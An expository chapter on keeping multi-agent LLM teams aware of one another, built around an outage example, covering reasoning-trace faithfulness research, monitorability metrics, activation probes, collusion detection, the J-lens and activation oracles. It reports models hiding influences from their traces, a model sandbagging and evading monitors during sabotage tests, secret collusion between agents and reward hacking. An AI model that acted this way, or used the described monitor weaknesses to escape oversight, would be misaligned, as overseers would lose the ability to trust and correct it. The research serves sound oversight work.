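When two agents work on the same files or objects, each should be able to see what the other is currently doing. The software should label any fact it copies between them with the name of the agent that supplied it. Agents don't need a channel for sharing facts that each should re-read at the source anyway, such as the version currently in use.

A workspace is better for facts that several agents need at different times. The planned deletion of the old column belongs there, along with the responsible agent's name and the time of the last change. If the deletion moves from 14:30 to 14:15, the database agent should also message the coordinator, because the coordinator may not check the workspace again before ordering a rollback. The database agent should state the consequence ("after 14:15, version 51 won't work") and ask the coordinator what it now plans to do.

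A coordinator becomes worthwhile when there is too much material for each agent to read. When it asks an agent a question, it should explain what it intends to do with the answer. Before a decision that would be hard to reverse, it should ask the agents that have said least for any fact that could change the decision.

If two agents have incompatible instructions, they should stop and refer the matter to someone with authority over both tasks. The builder has to name that person in advance and give the agents a way to reach them.

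## Making each agent's written reasoning visible

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can contain things that an agent's messages leave out. Suppose that at 14:20 the coordinator of the outage team asks the deployment agent to reset the connection to the bank. Just before sending the request, it wrote:

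> One payment in twelve is failing, and the errors are timeouts. Last month's timeouts came from the bank, so it's probably the bank again. Version 52 went live at 14:02, but it passed its tests. I'll have the connection reset. If payments are still failing at 14:35, I'll roll back to version 51, which the database agent says still works.

The trace adds information to a routine-looking request at all three levels of awareness. For perception, it shows that the coordinator has read the failure rate, the type of error and the time of the release. For comprehension, it shows that the coordinator suspects the bank mainly because of last month's outage. For projection, it contains a plan to roll back at 14:35, five minutes after the database agent deletes the column that version 51 needs. Anyone who reads the trace and knows about the deletion has ten minutes to prevent the clash. Without the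 trace, the first sign of trouble would be the rollback order, which would come too late.

The trace doesn't show why the coordinator overlooked the deletion. The notice may never have entered the coordinator's context window, or the coordinator may have received it but not connected it with the rollback. A saved copy of the window would show which happened, so each trace is worth storing with the input that preceded it. If the notice never arrived, the builder needs to repair the channel. If it did arrive, the builder probably needs to add to the notice how the deletion affects version 51.

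All this assumes that the trace reflects what led the coordinator to act as it did, a property called faithfulness.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly see what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a possible cause and check whether the reasoning trace includes it. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and then ask the question again with a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, which the researchers pick at random from those the model did not choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should include the hint.

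In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning traces that left out the hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so the models weren't omitting the hints to save space. When training rewarded models for answers they could get from hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

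Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 runs where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

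Small differences between models mean little in this test, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young counted acknowledgements in the same cases using three different methods. The test may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and an overseer may be able to tell what a model is doing even when the model doesn't name every influence on it.

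### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A model can use a hint like "the professor says A" without writing anything, but it can't do a long calculation that way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this difference in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematical problems that they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. For example, a note in some code gave the answer as the length of a certain phrase plus 4,002.

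METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing out some reasoning. Only three plausibly had a trace that neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard for faithfulness is looser than Anthropic's. If a model writes that the numbers came to it in a dream but then writes out the calculation from the clue, METR counts the trace as faithful because a reader can see where the answer came from.

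METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had, and wrongly suspected 3.8% of the honest solutions. However, the models usually ignored the clues until METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to change this, and that prompt may also have led them to mention the clues more often. Arav Dhoot later found a similar pattern in eleven models from six families, which often followed simple hints without saying so but rarely did this with hints that required computation.

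Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that traces can be unreliable even when the model needs them to reach its answer. They gave Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis, and compared the answers with and without a particular detail about the patient. They treated the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it answered immediately.

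Their measure also works for the coordinator. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs in which it blames the bank when its window mentions last month's outage, and *p*₀ the share when the window doesn't. At least this fraction of the answers that blame the bank must then owe something to the mention:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If *p*₁ is 50% and *p*₀ is 30%, *R* is 0.2/0.5 = 40%. Let π be the share of those answers whose traces acknowledge the influence. The score is π/*R*, capped at 1. If 10% of the traces acknowledge it, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The calculation shows that many traces must be leaving something out, but not which ones, because some runs would have blamed the bank anyway.

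In the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain the contrast with earlier results by the role the reasoning plays. A model needs many steps to work out a clue, whereas a patient's sex can affect the diagnosis while the model is writing about something else. They expect traces to become reliable about a factor once the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to it, but they haven't tested how many that would take.

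A plan like the 14:35 rollback tends to show up in the coordinator's trace because it takes several steps to work out. Last month's outage might have influenced the coordinator just as much without being mentioned. Readers should therefore take stated plans and premises seriously, but shouldn't assume that a fact missing from the trace had no effect.

### Measuring how well a monitor can do

Overseers may care less about whether a trace is a complete account than about what they can predict from it. OpenAI researchers Guan and colleagues published a set of evaluations for this in December 2025. For them, an agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can correctly predict some chosen feature of what it does. The monitor is usually another language model. As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the method, the monitor reads the trace and some information about the task, but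 not the final answer. There are three kinds of evaluation:

- **Intervention.** The researchers run the same task with and without some influence, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether the influence shows in the reasoning.
- **Process.** The monitor judges whether the model took a certain step, such as using a particular theorem in a proof. For the outage team, the step might be checking the deletion schedule.
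- **Outcome property.** The monitor predicts something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the main score as sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it clears. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 runs in which the coordinator skipped the schedule and clears 90 of 100 runs in which the coordinator checked it, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging every run would score 1 × 0 = 0, and flagging runs by coin toss would score about 0.25. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same monitor.

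Intervention evaluations also miss some misunderstandings. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that its version counts an influence only if it changes the outcome. If the coordinator blames the bank but still rolls back in time, its mistake doesn't affect the score, even though the same mistake could cause an outage next week.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning traces and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages inside innocent-looking text.

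OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, the safety document released with the model, as saying that monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

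OpenAI also says that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on the traces, some of the drop could be because the traces contained less. A later revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring.

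According to the news site Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This increase doesn't necessarily explain the drop in monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability across twelve models and found that the relationship between them depended on which instruction the models had to follow and which evaluation the researchers used.

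Most of this research is about detecting misconduct. A confused coordinator has no reason to hide its belief about the bank, so monitors may do better at finding honest misunderstandings than at catching deliberate deception. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning will also leave out innocent mistakes. A builder who moves a team to a new model should therefore repeat the measurement on the team's own tasks, by planting a few misunderstandings and counting how many the monitor finds.

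### The case for keeping reasoning readable

The decline worries researchers because readable reasoning may be hard to replace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, bases its main argument on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, works. To produce each piece of text, a transformer passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the top can return to the bottom only as text the model has written. A chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the trace.

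That doesn't guarantee that people can understand the trace. Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the ordinary way. They also point out that models often write down more than they need to. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and developers have used traces to discover that a test was broken or that a model recognised it as a test. This tendency is useful to overseers, but training could remove it, so it is a weaker basis for safety than a model's need to write down its reasoning.

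Several ordinary decisions by developers could make traces less useful. Training heavily on correct answers alone does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in plain English. Rewarding reasoning for being short or looking acceptable may make it a less accurate account of what drives the model's decisions. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numerical states. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts it interviewed were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

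*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects that traces often differ from a model's real decision process, yet researchers still present them as explanations. Among the papers it examined, 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems treated chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable. The mismatch is a good reason not to give a patient or a judge a trace as the explanation of a decision. It is a weaker objection to using traces to look for problems, since a trace can alert people to a problem without explaining it.

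Korbak and colleagues raise other objections themselves. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, so a clean trace can create false confidence. More capable models may learn to conceal their reasoning. A promise never to interfere with traces could also rule out training methods that would make models reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh monitorability against other benefits, rather than to preserve it at any cost.

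I'd expect nothing in these objections to stop a builder from saving traces.

### When the raw trace is unavailable

Some models write no reasoning, and some providers withhold the raw trace or supply only a summary. The agent's final answer is a poor substitute for the trace. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of a hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. They may also have left it out because they weren't asked to explain themselves in the answer.

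The builder can ask for that explanation by having an agent write a short decision note before any important action. The note could list the facts the agent relied on, their sources, its interpretation and its next step. For example, "Timeouts began at 14:02 (log); I think the bank is responsible; I'll roll back at 14:35 if the reset fails" would reveal most of the coordinator's mistake. Because the agent writes the note for a reader, the note may be tidier than the reasoning behind it. Asking for a note can also change the decision. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues cite work in which asking models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on some tasks that suit quick, intuitive answers.

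If the provider supplies a summary, a reader can judge it by two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes what is needed to reach the answer). The paper includes a prompt that lets an ordinary language model rate both. A summary with high ratings would be coherent, but it could still omit what influenced the agent. Changing a fact in a copy of the agent's window, as in the earlier test of the coordinator, doesn't depend on the summary.

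Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, try to reconstruct the missing reasoning without disturbing the original agent. Their system works like this:

1. A second agent, the surrogate, uses the same model and settings as the original.
2. The surrogate receives the original prompt as the beginning of a text and the original answer as the end, and fills in reasoning between them. If the model can't fill gaps, the surrogate works through the prompt step by step, and the system discards any attempt that reaches a different answer.
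3. The system hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the original model's answer probabilities change. A large change means that the hidden part mattered.
4. A language model rejects reconstructions that dwell on unimportant parts of the prompt or neglect important ones.
5. Another model summarises what the remaining reconstructions, at least ten in the experiments, have in common.

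The third step gives the strongest evidence because it tests the original model. If hiding last month's outage makes the coordinator much less likely to blame the bank, the outage influenced its judgment, regardless of any written explanation. The other steps produce a plausible line of reasoning for an answer the surrogate already has.

The researchers first tried Watson on two failures of AutoCodeRover, an agent that repairs reported software bugs. In one, the reconstructed reasoning kept returning to a test file, although the bug was elsewhere. A developer added a hint that the fix wouldn't be in a test file, and the agent then found the right place. The second repair also succeeded, but the bug report already named the method that needed fixing, so the developer might have written the same hint without Watson.

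They then automated the process. One language model wrote a hint after seeing only the agent's answer, or after seeing the answer and Watson's reconstruction, and the agent tried again. The tests used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and two agents that had to locate bugs:

| Task | Correct after hint from answer only | Correct after hint from answer and reconstruction |
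|---|---|---|
| MMLU, surrogate fills the gap | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| MMLU, surrogate reasons afresh | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| AutoCodeRover | 71 of 103 | 75 of 103 |
| OpenHands | 33 of 57 | 34 of 57 |

The MMLU figures are averages of three runs with 374 questions each. None of the differences was statistically significant, so Watson may have helped slightly or not at all.

The researchers also compared its reconstructions with real traces from Qwen3-8B, a small model that can work with or without written reasoning. The two modes gave the same answer to 307 questions. A language-model judge found that the reconstruction and the real trace followed essentially the same reasoning for 212 of these and differed for the other 95. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that some of the reconstructions might be more accurate than the real traces, which can be unfaithful. That's possible, but the experiment had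 no independent way to tell which was right. The model may also have reached the same answer by different routes in the two modes.

For an outage team, Watson is best suited to suggesting, after the outage, what may have influenced an agent's decision. A suggestion that the coordinator may have relied on last month's outage is useful if a builder then removes the line about that outage and reruns the decision. Running ten or more reconstructions for every decision would be hard to justify during an outage.

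### Whether agents should read one another's traces

If the database agent had read the coordinator's trace at 14:20, it could have warned about the column immediately. But if the log agent had read there that the bank was probably at fault, it might have started to interpret every ambiguous timeout as more evidence against the bank. If it had then reported that the logs pointed to the bank, the coordinator would have seemed to have a second opinion, although both opinions came from last month's outage.

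Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. If the second and third agents adopt the first one's conclusion, the probability falls to 70%, even though the vote is now unanimous. Copies of one model will share some errors even if they never communicate, so keeping them apart probably improves accuracy by less than 8.4 percentage points.

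*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* offers the most relevant evidence on reviewers and shared reasoning. The study replayed four days of computer activity that included an attack, and had GPT-4.1 agents investigate 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which were related to the attack. For each alert, an agent searched the records, then dismissed the alert or escalated it to a human analyst.

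Two of the five methods in the study made an agent review its own decision with its earlier reasoning still in the context window. This did much more harm than good:

| Review method | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (criticise and revise) | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification (write and answer checking questions) | 25 | 132 |

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly changed escalations to dismissals, and the attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records, so it was usually reinterpreting what it had already seen.

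The researchers then built AIDA, in which separate agents investigate, challenge and decide. The investigator commits to a conclusion and cites evidence for it. The challenger sees both, but not the investigator's private reasoning. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. In one case, the investigator was 95% confident that seven logins to one account within three minutes were part of an attack. The challenger noted that there had been no failed logins and that all seven came from one address inside the network, as they would if an email program kept reconnecting. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

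AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five earlier methods. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times, correctly each time. The study never tested a challenger that could read the investigator's hidden reasoning, so these results don't show whether hiding it helped. As the login case shows, the challenger did receive the investigator's stated argument, so AIDA hid only the reasoning behind it.

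A smaller test on 300 of the alerts suggests that other parts of the design account for most of the system's performance. The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks. The investigator alone scored 0.917, already far above the best earlier method's 0.744 on the full set. Nobody reviewed its decisions, so hiding its reasoning can't explain the gap. Its instructions, which included a warning that an empty search doesn't prove an alert harmless, may explain part of it. The complete system scored 0.952 and the version without a challenger 0.946, a difference easily explained by chance. All 31 reversals cancelled false alarms, and the reviewers caught none of the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed.

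Keeping investigations independent wasn't enough either. One earlier method, which ran three separate investigations of each alert and took a majority vote, missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. If only one of the three investigations finds the decisive record, the other two outvote it, much as a group can ignore the one member with the key fact in a hidden-profile task. But the five methods made different mistakes. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one method, while the best single method caught about 134. Escalating every alert that any method flagged would also have sent analysts 143 harmless ones. Disagreement between methods would therefore work better as a reason to look for more evidence than as the basis for a final decision.

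We still need an experiment in which several groups of agents receive the same evidence and face the same decisions. In one condition each agent would see only the others' answers, in another it would also see their traces, and in a third it would see a list of the facts they used. Some groups should start with a planted error and others with a correct but unpopular answer. Researchers could then count how often reading a trace helps agents catch the error and how often it leads them to adopt it.

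Until such results exist, it makes sense to share the parts of the trace that other agents can check. For example, they can easily compare a planned rollback at 14:35 with the deletion schedule. The log agent can wait to read a judgement such as "It's probably the bank again" until it has recorded its own.

### Who sees the trace, and what they may do with it

Overseers should normally have access to the full traces and the accompanying context windows and actions. An automated monitor can read every trace and pass on the few that need a person's attention. It should do this before any action that would be hard to reverse, such as deleting the column, but it can read the traces for routine actions afterwards.

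The other agents need less, and a good default is a short note that gives the facts used, the assumptions made and the next planned action, with the author's name and the time. Agents that have to judge the same question should record their answers before reading one another's arguments. But agents should share conflicting plans without waiting for those answers. For example, if the coordinator intends to use version 51 after 14:30, the database agent should find out at once. Full traces can then help resolve disagreements, provided the agent reading them can also check the original evidence.

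It is harder to decide whether to show traces to customers. Customers might notice problems that developers missed, but Korbak and colleagues warn that showing the traces could pressure a company to train its models to produce reasoning that looks harmless. They make no recommendation.

The same concern applies to any use of traces in training. If a developer penalises a model whenever its trace contains a bad plan, the model may stop making bad plans, or it may only stop writing them down. Even using a monitor to find and repair flaws in training tasks could, over many rounds, favour models whose traces reveal less. *Learning to Be Monitored* explores the opposite approach, training models so that monitors can detect more from their reasoning. This could help if the improvement carries over to influences and monitors outside the training.

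The safest default for developers is to use traces for diagnosis and reward agents for results. Developers who do train on traces should keep one monitor and one set of planted misunderstandings out of training, and check after each round whether that monitor still finds them.

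## Reading what agents know but do not write

Suppose the coordinator of the outage team blames the bank but never says so in its messages or reasoning trace, so nobody corrects it. The belief may still show up in its activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Whoever runs the model can record these numbers, but a builder who uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't. This kind of inspection is therefore mainly available to providers and to people who run open-weight models themselves.

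A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through dozens of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds its results. The numbers identify little more than the token itself at first, and by the last layer they determine the model's prediction of the next token. Anything the model works out without writing it down has to be in the numbers at the layers in between.

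### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one fact from the activations. To build one for "the bank is at fault", a researcher runs the model on many cases in which its belief is already known, and records the activations from the same place in the model each time. If *x* is the list of activations from one case, a linear probe estimates the probability that the model holds the belief as

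*ŷ* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w*, then adds up the products and a constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. With only two activations, *x* = (1.5, 0.5), and with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average error over *N* cases, where *y* is 1 if the model holds the belief and 0 if it doesn't:

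*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)]

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained such probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" followed the story. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor believed it.

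The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Later layers may ignore it, much as a log file can contain a line that no program ever opens. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed. They counted a story only if the model was right both when the character had seen the change and when the character had missed it:

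| Direction of the push | Both versions right |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Random | 32% |
| "The character believes it" | 29% |
| "The character believes it, but it is false" | 58% |

The direction in the third row came from probes that could predict the character's belief, yet pushing along it did nothing useful. Pushing along the last direction clearly affected the model's answers, but it also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% when the character had seen the change.

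Later work found similar representations in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found many attention heads that track a character's belief in LLaVA-Next-Video, which also processes video. *Mechanist* (2026) located "belief heads" in the Pythia models and showed that disabling them impairs the models' handling of beliefs. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while representations of the truth are fairly stable. A probe for what the coordinator thinks the database agent knows would therefore probably be less reliable than one for what the coordinator itself believes.

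### Beliefs that an agent reports badly

Probes can sometimes recover more than an agent reports when asked. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared probes with models' own answers in games with hidden information, and the probes estimated the hidden facts more accurately in four of five cases. The probes might have inferred those facts themselves from game information that the activations merely repeated. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the raw information in the prompt, and concluded that the activations contained an estimate the model had worked out. A tester who only questions copies of an agent could therefore underestimate what it understands.

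The timing of the reading also matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used probes to read an agent's situation in a grid with a key and a door. Before the agent reasoned, the probes identified whether it had the key with 100% accuracy and which of 39 locations it was in with 34.8% accuracy. After it reasoned, their accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key and 13.1% for the location, which random guessing would get right 2.6% of the time. The agent may lose track of some facts as it reasons, or it may still hold them in a form that the probes can't read. For the outage team, it would make sense to take one reading when the deletion notice arrives and another just before the rollback order.

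### Reading several agents at once

The studies that come closest to measuring a group's shared understanding from activations are about secret collusion. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, put a probe on each agent and combined the scores. This is difficult because nobody knows which agents are working together, and four agents can form 2⁴ − 4 − 1 = 11 subgroups of two or more. One method finds the subgroup whose collusion would best explain the scores, then compares that explanation with the possibility that nobody is colluding. No method did best on every task.

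The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of collusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which the colluders signalled to each other in public. With the best rule for each of four models, the probes scored 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts and guiding examples, detected the collusion in only 11 of 20 such games. The probes transferred less well to collusion that arose without instructions.

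Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, showed that such scores can be misleading. In the earlier tests, researchers had told every colluder to collude and had told no honest agent to do so. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it, and agents that could choose freely whether to join:

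| Probe and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' published method, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples, instruction present | 1.00 |
| The same probe, instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices, instruction removed | 0.73 |

The activations contained some information about the agents' decisions, but much less than the first results suggested. The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of the collusion attempts at a threshold that raised a false alarm in 1% of honest discussions. Testing after the vote also inflated results in this field. A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

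A builder could easily make the same mistake with an honest team. Suppose the builder trains a probe to distinguish coordinators that have read "the bank is down" from coordinators that haven't. The probe may learn only to detect that sentence, which a search of the context window would find with less compute. The training cases also need to include coordinators that read the claim and rejected it, and the builder has to test the probe before the rollback order reveals whether the coordinator believed the claim.

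Even a good probe may be too noisy to judge one conversation. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, had pairs of models argue for ten rounds from opposing positions and trained a classifier to read agreement from their activations. The models seldom changed their stated positions, but the internal score reversed direction on more than half of the turns. A clear pattern appeared only when the researchers pooled many conversations. Let *a* be the share of agreeing pairs that disagree on the next turn, and *b* the share of disagreeing pairs that agree. If every pair starts in disagreement, the share that agrees after *t* turns should be

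*p*(*t*) = *b*/(*a* + *b*) × [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*]

If *a* is 5% and *b* is 20%, 46% of pairs agree after three turns, and the share levels off at 80%. The formula's predictions differed from the observed rates by about 7 percentage points on average, and a simple power law related the average internal score to the formula's curve. The formula could help a builder compare two team designs over hundreds of runs, but it can't be used to tell whether the coordinator and the log agent agree at 14:20 today.

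Simhi and colleagues also found that when a model changed its mind, it expressed agreement before its activations fully reflected the change. An agent that writes "agreed" may therefore not yet be working from the new belief. But the classifier was trained only on turns before anyone changed position, so it may be bad at recognising the new belief in a model that has just changed its mind.

### The J-space

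A probe can find only what someone trained it to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a tiny change to the activations *h*_ℓ at layer ℓ would alter the activations at the top of the model, both for the current token *t* and for later tokens *t*′. They then averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

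*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. The averaging picks out concepts the model could talk about, whether or not it is about to.

For example, when the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps put the intended answer first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

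The J-space consists of the activations that a small number of these word directions can produce in combination. Typically about 25 directions are active at once. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they affect the model's answers far more than that share suggests. The researchers also built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the part outside changed it in 28%. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the part outside changed the answer in 6% of trials.

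Another experiment shows that a concept can appear in the list even when the model's task doesn't depend on its J-space representation. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during both tasks.

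In an outage team, an overseer could use the lens to get a second view of the coordinator just before it acts. If "bank" appeared near the top of the word list and "column" did not appear at all, the overseer would have a reason to ask about the deletion. A monitor could also compare the word lists of several agents and flag a concept that only one of them seems to be using. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so builders could try this without access to Claude's activations.

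But the lens lists words without showing what the agent believes about them. "Bank" could appear because the coordinator blames the bank or because it has just ruled the bank out. Unless someone extends it, the lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which "the column goes at 14:30" does not. A missing word is weak evidence too, because models do many routine things without the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it did badly at tasks that needed several steps it did not write out. On mathematical problems, writing out the steps made the model much less dependent on the J-space. The lens is therefore likely to be most useful when an agent writes little. When an agent writes a lot, its trace may be easier to read than the lens output.

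### Translating activations into sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Because it answers in sentences, it could express the difference between blaming the bank and ruling it out. Software inserts the activations into the oracle's input in place of words, and an overseer can then ask, "What does this agent think caused the failures?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a wide range of tasks, because earlier versions had learned only narrow ones, such as describing the model's beliefs about its user.

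The answers are hard to check because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare them with. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a second model as the check. One model turns the activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic counts a description as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The two models train together, so the descriptions should capture more of the activation as training continues.

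This measures how much information the sentence carries about the activation, not whether the sentence is true. If the first model always wrote "the network is slow" when the coordinator blamed the bank, the second could learn to rebuild the activation correctly from that false sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, but an overseer also needs to know how often a particular claim is correct.

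The oracle's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites evidence that a model's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to its accuracy, and found the same problem in some oracles. One remedy it describes is to ask the oracle several times and keep only answers that agree. But repetition won't help if the oracle misses the same thing every time, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

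A builder can measure the translators' accuracy on the team's own work by planting beliefs in the agents. The builder could prepare 100 coordinators that blame the bank and 100 that have considered and rejected that idea, confirm each coordinator's belief from its later actions, and count how many of the translators' descriptions are right. If the builder already knows which fact matters, a probe trained for that fact is simpler and needs less compute. The translators are more useful for finding misunderstandings that nobody thought to look for.

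### How agents can exchange activations

If activations hold information that agents don't write down, agents might work better by passing activations to each other directly. Such latent messages rely on the key-value (KV) cache. As a model reads, each layer stores a key and a value for every token. The model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to get information from them. The cache saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token.

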